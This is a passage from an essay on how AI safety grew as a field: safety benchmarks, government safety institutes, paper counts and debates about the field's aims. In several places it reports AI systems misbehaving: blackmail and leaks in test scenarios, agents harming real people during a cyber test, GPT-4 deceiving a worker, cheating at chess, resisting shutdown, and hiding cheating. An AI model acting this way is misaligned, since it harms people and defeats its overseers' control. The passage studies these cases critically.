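About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results had a lower F1, although all five could distinguish unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent. The model that was best at recognising harmless records had an F1 only 0.012 higher than the program's.

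Wang and colleagues confirmed that the link with capability depends on the metric. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard test of knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. They also showed that small samples can easily mislead. The second correlation had been 0.85 for their first nine models, and an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, disappeared when the sample grew from seven models (a correlation of −0.64) to 18 (0.02). Ren and colleagues had used a larger sample of 26 chat models, but their exact figures could also shift with a different set.

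AgentHarm's main score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to help a criminal and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models, got the best safety score, and it also wrongly flagged 96% of R-Judge's harmless records. On another test, more capable models tended to be more willing to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, which fits the 2024 finding on sycophancy.

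Some safety gains seem to be separate from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agents, reports that training for safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than general scaling would predict. *Frontier Lag* (2026) extends the safetywashing method to academic papers' claims about what AI can do, checking, for example, whether the papers report which model version they tested.

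### Two institutes drop "safety" from their names

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said in the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that its work "won't change". Under the announcement, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would gain a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks remained central to its work. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

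Critics saw the change as a retreat. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, and that future risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute had given up part of AI safety as Harding and Kirk-Giannini broadly define it, but had kept the dangers that mattered most under the founders' narrower definition. However, its new name drew attention to criminals and away from loss of control.

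The American change went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with companies, and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". But its duties now included assessing the state of international AI competition and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The statement mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' AI systems.

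MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The list of tests supports the first reading, because an evaluator who measured whether models could help to make chemical weapons could have carried on with the same work. But the body's list of duties also included promoting the industry, which supports Carvao's reading.

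The names kept changing. In October 2026 *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) mentioned the British institute's work with a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently the American centre's latest name. By then President Trump was campaigning to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", as Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

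Meanwhile, the US government expanded its testing. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform for grading models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Models should be less likely to have memorised the answers if their developers have not seen the data. In August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The underlying order asks companies to show the government powerful models before releasing them (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check its tests for the faults that Bean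 and Yu had found elsewhere.

### What the tests changed

Evaluation can lead to better safeguards. Anthropic's blackmail tests prompted its researchers to work out which kinds of training would prevent such behaviour and why the usual kind had not. The British institute's tests find weaknesses while a company can still correct them, though the institute cannot force the company to do so. In October 2026 the institute said that dangers were now appearing earlier, during development. It offered to help companies agree on better practices but did not seek to make them compulsory.

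The effect of benchmarks has been less certain. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who build safety benchmarks. They hoped their work would guide progress and help hold companies accountable, but many got little feedback on how anyone used it, and some doubted that such scores meant much. People in industry also described doing safety evaluations without benchmarks.

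Even so, more of the founders' mission has entered ordinary practice through evaluation than through RLHF or robustness research. Governments now employ people to look for catastrophic risks in particular models, which no government did when Bostrom opened his institute. But these evaluators focus most on dangers they can turn into tasks, such as a person misusing a model for hacking or for its knowledge of pathogens. It is much harder to write a task that shows whether a model would resist correction once it was able to.

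One of the British institute's tests exposed this gap. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents had internet access, because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that their task did not require. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, but this behaviour was closer to what the founders had feared. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It was able to resume most of the paused tests by 1 October.

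## Where AI safety research is done and published, 2020–2026

Governments now employ people to test AI systems, but this is weak evidence that academic computer scientists have taken up AI safety. Their conference papers are better evidence, because machine learning researchers publish at leading conferences as researchers in most disciplines publish in journals. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorted 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences, seven in machine learning and language processing and three in AI ethics.

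| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The conferences nearly tripled in size. If safety had kept its 2020 share of papers, they would have accepted about 100 safety papers in 2025. Safety also overtook ethics in 2025, when ethics had 1,213 papers.

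The seven mainstream conferences accounted for 97.1% of the safety papers. The only other conferences in the sample were the three on ethics, so the figure shows only that safety researchers send their papers to machine learning conferences rather than ethics conferences. It doesn't measure how much safety research never reaches a conference.

### How a language model sorted the papers

A language model used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Safety meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to guard against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The model included doubtful papers among the safety candidates, which totaled 3,172. A related model then checked whether safety was the main aim of each candidate or one of its main aims, and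 2,182 papers passed.

Silva then repeated both rounds on samples of the papers with a model from another company. The two agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics. They agreed on 85% in the second round, but most candidates pass that round, so two models answering almost at random would agree often too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

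Here chance agreement was about 72%, so κ is 0.13/0.28, or 0.46, which is only moderate. Another statistic, which is less distorted by lopsided answers, gives 0.79. One author read the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed in this round and agreed with the original model on 29. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared remain in the count.

The thirteenfold growth figure depends on the second round, which is the least reliable step. Silva reports that the share of candidates was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the share of confirmed papers in every year. Without the second round, safety would therefore have grown about fourfold, from roughly 2% of papers to roughly 8%.

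The definition of safety matters at least as much. Silva compared the results with an earlier classification that also counted robustness, uncertainty and all research on explaining models. Of 1,882 papers that the earlier study classed as safety, Silva put 27% under safety and another 31% under reliability in the first round. Including the reliability class would more than double the number of these papers that count as safety. Most research on fooling image classifiers falls in that class, so Silva's totals leave out much of the large literature on adversarial examples. But Silva's definition is broad in one respect, because it includes general research on how models represent information or reason, even in toy models that could not cause harm.

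### What the papers are about

| Main topic | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 |
| Agent foundations | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 |
| Control (limiting what a model can do even if it is misaligned) | 2 |
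| Biological risk | 1 |

The first three topics make up 72% of safety papers, while the last four have 28 papers in total. Machine learning conferences have therefore published very little on deception and loss of control, the central fears of the field's founders.

That doesn't mean researchers have neglected it to the same degree. Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and did not count forum posts. Tests for dangerous capabilities often appear in these places. Each paper is also counted under only one main topic, so a paper on an attack that gets a model to lie could count as red-teaming. The 28 papers are therefore a poor measure of how much work exists, though they are a fair measure of what the main conferences have accepted under these headings.

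The number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same, at six in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282.

The conference papers also relied on machine learning's usual evidence. About 94% used automated measurements, compared with 69% of ethics papers, and about 1% studied people. More than a third of the safety abstracts described no harm. Some researchers may care a good deal about catastrophe but leave it out for academic readers, as Hendrycks did in 2021. Still, a student who learned the subject from these papers could easily miss why people started the field.

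Silva asked whether safety research addresses harm to Black people and found that it hardly does. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because the definitions class most research on social bias as ethics. But Silva also examined the vocabulary of 254 papers on race, however they were classified, and only three described racial harm in terms of safety. Even research showing that filters for toxic language penalise speakers of African American English appeared as ethics. If AI safety's mission covers every harm from AI, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose, the conferences have left out a large part of it, as well as most of the part that concerned the field's founders.

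### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 216 terms associated with safety or ethics, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. They report that 83.1% of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

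They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. For every 100 links between the groups, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, would be within a group. The calculation works out exactly only because it has no separate category for "mixed" authors, who used terms from both subjects, and so must either leave them out or assign them to a side. Mixed authors were 51% of the regular authors in the network, which makes the division look less stark.

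Roytburg and Miller emphasise how few people connect the groups. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so this concentration is mostly a feature of the network rather than of safety and ethics in particular. Their evidence on distance is better, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels. By seven steps, pairs from different groups were no longer significantly harder to connect than pairs from the same group.

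None of this measures the gap between safety and the rest of machine learning, because the network includes only papers on safety or ethics. An author who wrote two safety papers and thirty on image compression looks the same in it as one who wrote only two safety papers.

### New people or new labels?

The number of papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and newcomers probably wrote most of the 2025 papers. They could be established computer scientists who took up the subject, or people whom the safety field recruited and trained itself. Only the arrival of established computer scientists would show a discipline absorbing the field.

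Someone could test for absorption by matching the people who wrote the 2025 safety papers to everything they had published before, including ordinary machine learning papers and posts on safety forums. An author with ten earlier papers on image recognition would be evidence of absorption, but one who had spent four years at a safety nonprofit would not. For a student with no earlier papers, one would need to know who supervised and funded her.

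Publication records alone would still not reveal relabelling. A researcher who studied how image classifiers work in 2019 could do much the same work in 2025 and call it interpretability for safety. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore found that most academics who moved to a new field kept their old topic, so it would be worth comparing each author's earlier and later abstracts. It would also help to follow authors after their safety grants end. Those who continue with the subject have probably adopted the mission, or at least found that their departments will reward the work.

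### Companies, nonprofits, fellowships and forums

AI companies produce much of the research that conference counts miss. They have the computers and the newest models, and according to Transformer, the median technical salary at OpenAI is about five times a computer science doctoral student's stipend. They also decide what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account of one company, and Anthropic did publish its own models' attempts at blackmail, but readers of company research can't know what the reviewers stopped.

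Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, offer more freedom. Most depend on donors close to effective altruism, partly because American government agencies have shown limited interest in alignment. The same donors pay for much of the training of new researchers. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. MATS recruits for AI safety much as graduate departments recruited for the movements Frickel and Gross studied.

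Many researchers also publish outside academic journals, posting first on LessWrong or on the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018. The Forum's founders said that two decades earlier they might have worked on a journal or conference instead, but that a forum allowed faster and more thorough review. To join the Alignment Forum, even people who work on alignment professionally usually have to earn the trust of existing members, often by posting good work on LessWrong.

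Krueger once asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers or didn't have time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. If he is right about the pace, an academic who waits for peer review will often be discussing models that nobody uses any more.

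In a 2023 study that Silva cites, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues call the result an "epistemic community", whose members share a concern with catastrophic risk, a set of methods and overlapping sources of money. They studied how it sustains itself through career advice, online forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. New specialties commonly do this. The phage group, for example, had a summer course and an agreed list of seven viruses. But Delbrück's students could check one another's claims by experimenting on bacteria, and claims about what goals a future AI system will have are much harder to check.

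### Washoe's water bird

Twelve researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote the most detailed criticism of the community's methods. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), compared research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". People took this as proof that she could combine words to create new meanings. Her trainers, who had raised her like a child, wrote down whatever impressed them and didn't check how often such pairs of signs would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had expected his own chimpanzee, Nim, to succeed, recorded all of Nim's sessions and counted his signs. He found that the trainers had unknowingly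 prompted Nim, and that Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs asking for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar habits in research on scheming. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA. People who retell the story usually omit that a researcher had suggested the website and operated the browser. In a study of models that cheated at chess, one model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating. But the study also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks, and those could have been mistakes.

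They also wanted better comparisons. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to answer as many questions as it can and then to shut down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way, which no one would consider dangerous. If models wavered equally often in both cases, the shutdown experiment would show only that they handle conflicting instructions badly.

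As far as Summerfield and colleagues could see, none of the main studies they discussed had passed formal peer review. Most were by a small set of overlapping authors who belonged to a close community and expected very powerful AI soon. This helps explain why Silva found only 14 papers on scheming and deception. Researchers were publishing the work elsewhere, so it reached newspapers and governments before outside referees had examined it.

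The comparison with apes is weaker in one respect than it was in 2025. Summerfield and colleagues could then fairly complain that the worrying behaviour came mostly from contrived stories. By October 2026, their own institute had reported agents acting against real people during a cyber test, with no story written to tempt them, and Washoe never did anything comparable. Summerfield and colleagues did not deny that AI might scheme, and their advice about experimental controls still holds. They also work on AI safety themselves, which complicates the charge of groupthink.

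### Is the insularity out of date?

The publication Transformer argued in late 2025 that friendships, shared housing and overlapping funders make it easy for a few ideas to dominate the field. Its main example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a network's computations step by step. Language-processing researchers complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored the academic literature and rediscovered existing methods. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra and a co-author wrote that academics had reason to join in anyway, because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

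Readers who replied to Transformer thought much of this was a few years old. One pointed out that training organisations now advertise well beyond effective altruism, and that companies, governments, startups, nonprofits and universities all do safety research. This reader also doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison. Another wrote that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and that the rest do work academics find uninteresting.

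These are readers' comments, and the one about MATS gives no figures. If that comment is right, it weakens both the charge of insularity and the case for absorption. Some of the growth in Silva's count would come from recruits the field had trained with its own donors' money, and the conferences would be selecting which part of the field's work other computer scientists see.

### A journal for what the conferences leave out

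In 2026 some of these researchers decided they needed a journal after all. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, argued that theoretical work on alignment was too demanding for blog comments and poorly suited to conferences that reward higher benchmark scores. *An alignment journal features and policies* adds that workshops don't offer formal publication, which would help a career, and that forum posts rarely get expert review unless they are popular. The journal plans to pay referees roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. For each accepted paper, one referee will write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses.

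The Alignment Journal seems to exclude much of the work that the conferences accept. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, a paper's main claim must still matter if one removes any particular model, dataset or benchmark from it. The editors will normally reject, without review, new benchmarks, attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and interpretability results with no formal claim about what they establish. They welcome work on agent foundations. The need for such a journal suggests that machine learning has not absorbed all of AI safety.

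The editors also worry about respectability. When a reader asked whether they would publish speculative philosophy, one reply was that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal. As in operations research, the most important questions may be the hardest to referee. The journal began inviting selected submissions in 2026 and planned to open to everyone in October. A pooled fund for AI safety paid for its first year.

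The field's own conferences and workshops have also multiplied. The nonprofit FAR.AI has run alignment workshops in six cities, most recently the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026). IASEAI, a conference on both safety and ethics, now publishes formal proceedings, and the final version of Roytburg and Miller's study appeared there in July 2026.

The number of academic posts in AI safety has grown within existing departments. The journal's senior editors include professors of electrical engineering at MIT and Stanford and a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London. One of its advisers, Jacob Tsimerman, is a mathematics professor in Toronto and also works on OpenAI's safety team. But AI safety still has no network of its own departments, so it is not a discipline by Jacobs's definition.

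Governments have reinforced this arrangement by paying researchers where they already work. Britain's Alignment Project offers up to £1 million to researchers in subjects from computer science to cognitive science, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board for AI Security Institute’s Alignment* (2025). In November 2026 New York's governor announced a state centre for AI safety research at Binghamton University. The centre will bring together more than 80 researchers, according to Keswani's *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety* (2026). They will stay at their own institutions and use the state's shared computers, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026). As with the area studies centres, university departments will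 decide whom to hire.

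## The argument over whether absorption is success or loss, 2022–2026

Computer scientists now publish over a thousand safety papers a year, and AI companies employ many of the field's best-known researchers. People who share the founders' worries disagree about whether this helps. Some think universities bring researchers and scrutiny that donors could never have bought. Others think the field has lost its purpose, that its purpose was always too narrow, or that its best people now work for the companies they should be restraining.

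### Counting academics who never mention extinction

The case for absorption rests largely on numbers. In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate how much academics contribute to AI safety without meaning to. His forum post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, starts from a rough count of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. Effective altruists had been telling one another that fewer than 100 people worked on making AI safe. Leech thought this left out researchers who study robustness or transparency for their own reasons, and whose results might also help people control a very capable system. He estimated their share of AI research as:

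relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research devoted to capabilities, and S is the share devoted to short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term control.

If there are 90,000 academics, with C at 90%, S at 5%, CS at 5% and SL at 10%, the relevant share is 0.95%, or the work of 855 people. Leech assumed that this work was 80% less useful than research aimed directly at the problem, so it is equivalent to the work of 171 direct researchers. A survey of the effective altruists' own safety research in 2019 covered about 110 people, so the two contributions would be of similar size.

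Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave Leech roughly a 30% chance of being right about this. He thought people with other goals would seldom help with the core problems, and he credited effective altruists with about 70% of the useful work. In the example, the 855 academics would then count as only 47 direct researchers, a discount of 94%. Another commenter thought the discount might be as low as 10%, which leaves 770 researchers, or as high as 98%, which leaves 17. The conclusion depends almost entirely on this discount, which nobody has measured. Leech later wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

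His examples also do little to support his argument. He listed nine useful academic ideas from about two decades, but said that two ideas from effective altruists in 2019 alone seemed more significant. Another critic pointed out that although thousands of academics study animals, nobody concludes that animal welfare has plenty of researchers.

Leech's argument is stronger on what he left out of his estimate. Universities have senior researchers who can train students, influence on governments, and access to public money. He also predicted that academics would do more safety research over time. The conference figures since then support that prediction, although few of the papers concern deception or loss of control.

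A commenter who was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics argued that companies will pay for robustness without a donor's help, because models that fail on unfamiliar images are a serious problem for their sellers. He wanted donors to spend less on such problems and more on neglected ones, such as explaining how a network computes its answers. On this view, absorption is useful to a patron mainly because it shows what the patron can stop funding.

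### A distinction that stopped working

Richard Ngo thinks safety researchers lost sight of the mission while still calling their work alignment. He argues in *What just happened?* that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning, and that "alignment research" is not reliably good for the world under any widely shared definition.

Many safety researchers had aimed to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Judging whether a project does that requires comparing the future with it to the future without it, and nobody can observe both. A researcher can nearly always imagine some future in which her favourite project helps. If the project also pays well and earns her the respect of powerful people, she has a strong incentive to believe in that future, and colleagues who dislike criticising one another won't correct her. Ngo calls the resulting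 tendency to produce the opposite of what one set out to achieve "pessimization".

One of his examples is Anthropic's first paper, which described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. No such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic was building one to have something to align, and that assistant later became a product. Academic incentives can have a similar effect without a product, as they did in robustness research.

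Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies systems made up of many agents, replied to Ngo with an example of how these incentives penalize researchers who choose not to publish. In early 2023 his group noticed some fairly obvious ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their working. It published none of this and carried on with its theoretical research, but then had trouble keeping people and raising money, at least until 2026. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known.

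Ngo argues that people who deceived themselves about their motives should not be trusted with more power. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because knowing that would require the kind of calculation he distrusts.

Sam Marks gave the best reply, in the comments on the essay. He agreed that capabilities and alignment are not really separate subjects, but drew the opposite lesson. He argued that anyone who studies one will run into questions about the other, and that a scientist who avoids half of those questions will do worse science. He also thinks practical uses help researchers tell real discoveries from illusory ones. The situation is also not as bad as it could be. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, people can read much of their reasoning, and the models are somewhat useful on tasks that no program can check.

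Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected, but he credited most of this to luck. Neither he nor Marks can prove his case for the field as a whole. Marks has a stronger case for individual methods, such as the training that reduced blackmail in Anthropic's tests, though his point about readable reasoning is weaker for the newest models.

Marks compared himself to an engineer who works on weapons targeting to spare civilians, knowing that the work will also make the army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it to a hypothetical group that forms in 1905 to prevent a great war. Some of its leaders join the weapons departments, and their accurate new weapons attract huge investment. New members then assume that the group exists to work on weapons, and nobody can tell who still wants to prevent the war.

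### Harms the founders left out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this whole argument assumes too narrow a mission for AI safety, which they would define to include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They distinguish between the concept people believe they are using and the one that guides their decisions. Many safety researchers would agree with the broad definition if asked, yet treat research on bias or surveillance as marginal.

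Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the definition of AI safety because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments consult. A minister who asks "AI safety experts" for advice may hear a lot about biological weapons and nothing about surveillance. The two want researchers on both kinds of harm to work together more, and both groups to be present when politicians discuss AI safety. By their standard, a computer scientist who adopts the name and studies bias is still pursuing the field's mission.

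The definition is stricter than it looks because it depends on the researcher's aim. If an engineer makes speech recognition more reliable to sell phones, and her method later helps to control a dangerous system, Leech would count her contribution. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would not call it AI safety research, since she wasn't trying to prevent harm.

A defender of the founders could accept the broad definition and still give every pound to preventing extinction, arguing that extinction would be worse and that fewer people are working on it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask people to judge each project on its merits, which does not rule this out. So their definition would probably change who gets consulted more than how a committed donor spends money.

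Ngo has a different complaint about broad definitions, which is that people disagree about what is harmful. In *What just happened?* he notes that Anthropic's early research on "harmless" assistants covered topics such as gender bias and opinions on gay marriage. He thinks AI companies have used the word "safety" to impose political views. He is right that somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and a company may decide in its own favour. That is a reason to argue openly about social harms, but it doesn't show that they belong to another field.

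### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Yoshua Bengio is more worried about companies than about universities. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, an open letter of 8 October 2026, he addresses the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He once blamed worries about AI safety on science fiction, until ChatGPT changed his mind. He now writes that he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He grants that company staff have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model.

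Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025 that is trying to build AI that stays under human control. He reports that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work, but says it lacks time and people. His argument may still be right, but he would benefit if readers acted on it.

Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team when Bengio wrote. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that every leading company underinvests in safety because falling behind would harm it too much. Companies that agreed to slow down could also be breaking competition law. He thinks politicians won't act while only the companies can see how fast AI is improving, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He was about to join METR, which assesses AI companies'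 systems from outside.

The fullest case for working inside a company came nearly a year earlier. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argues that a leading AI company can do useful things that nobody else can, such as showing other companies how to test for danger and sharing evidence of danger that governments will believe. Carlsmith thinks the industry would look worse without Anthropic. He also supports restraint, but points out that a pause mostly provides time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe.

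Carlsmith accepted that Anthropic might already employ too much of the field's talent and that by joining he would add to the problem. He also expected his colleagues, salary and shares to put some pressure on his views. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for what he published about his work there. If he couldn't write as he wanted, he would regard that as a strong reason to leave.

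Events in September 2026 gave both sides some support. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned, key people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Employment clearly hadn't silenced them, but being free to call the company dangerous doesn't mean they could slow it down. They also stayed, and Coxon described an atmosphere in which people accept the race and concentrate on making their own work safe.

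Outsiders are often influential because they used to be insiders. Kulveit gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who attracted attention as a critic of OpenAI partly because he had worked there. Had he been more cautious and never joined, he might have gone unnoticed. His case gives some support for joining, but not for staying. Another commenter replied that people who join the empire occasionally leak its invasion plans, but far more often end up assisting it.

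### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Suppose a company's safety team finds a training method that halves the number of dangerous medical answers its chatbot gives and also makes the chatbot more pleasant to use. Sales rise by a billion dollars, and the company spends the money on a larger model without anyone learning anything about whether that model would accept correction.

People who agree on all of this could still disagree about whether the team had succeeded. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count the better medical answers as safety research. Bengio would worry about the larger model. Leech would ask whether the method might help control that model. Ngo wants researchers to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, so he would ask whether the team had said in advance what would make it stop.

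Other disagreements are about facts, and evidence could settle some of them.

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| How much research with other aims helps people control capable AI? | Tracing where the methods now in use came from |
| Do safety staff change what companies release? | Company records of releases that staff delayed or altered |
| Would AI have advanced as fast without safety researchers? | Very little, since nobody can rerun the past decade |
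| Do bias and surveillance belong to the mission? | No evidence can settle this, because it is a choice of purpose |
| Should the field make powerful AI safe, or stop companies from building it for now? | Evidence on how soon safety is achievable, though people also differ in how much risk they accept |

Companies hold most of the evidence on the second question, so a researcher deciding whether to take Bengio's advice has to rely heavily on what colleagues tell her.

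### Abbott: posts and students

AI safety controls neither academic appointments nor undergraduate degrees, so Abbott's theory predicts that computer science and other established departments will keep choosing who studies it, and that academics will lose interest if another problem seems more urgent. The existing professorships in older departments fit the first prediction, but it is too early to test the second.

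The theory leaves out companies, which can hire safety researchers without departmental approval and at much higher salaries. It also assumes that research needs a steady supply of newly trained people. If AI agents progress from fixing easily measured alignment failures to doing most of what doctoral students do now, control of hiring will matter less and control of computing power and the newest models will matter more.

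### Frickel and Gross: critics, resources, recruits and a case that appeals

Frickel and Gross expect a movement to start with eminent critics, but AI safety gained them late. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports one of their latest appeals. AI safety had institutes, donors and recruits long before Bengio joined it, and a product, ChatGPT, finally persuaded him. Few intellectual movements study something that is enough on its own to persuade people to join. The eminent critics also object to what companies are doing at least as much as to what their colleagues think.

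Their second condition is access to resources, including rare equipment. AI safety is well funded, but companies own the most powerful models and the computers that run them. The theory therefore predicts that research will succeed most where companies are willing to host it, and some of that research will stay private. Marks reports that he publishes less than he used to, partly because his results involve details of how Anthropic trains its models, or would make those models more valuable. He would like governments to make AI companies set aside substantial computing power for research that the companies then publish.

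The third condition, regular contact with potential recruits, predicts the growth that has occurred, but not that recruits will learn why the research matters. One commenter on *What just happened?* doubted that the average scholar at MATS, the field's main training programme, really knows the central arguments about extinction. Another described junior researchers who copied Redwood Research's work on limiting what a misaligned model can do without understanding why Redwood had chosen it. Short grants and courses pushed them to start experiments within days, when six weeks of reading might have been more useful. These are only impressions, but they suggest that a field can gain people who use its methods faster than it gains people who share its mission.

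Finally, a movement needs to present its ideas in terms that matter to its audience. The founders' allies did this for machine learning researchers in 2016. Bengio did it for diplomats on 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He described AI agents that had launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating, and said that a person who did the same would be committing crimes. Diplomats can follow that comparison without a theory of rational agents. The theory of movements predicts that governments will respond most readily to the parts of AI safety that resemble problems they already handle, such as cyberattacks. They may then neglect the other parts.

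### Gamson: acceptance and real gains

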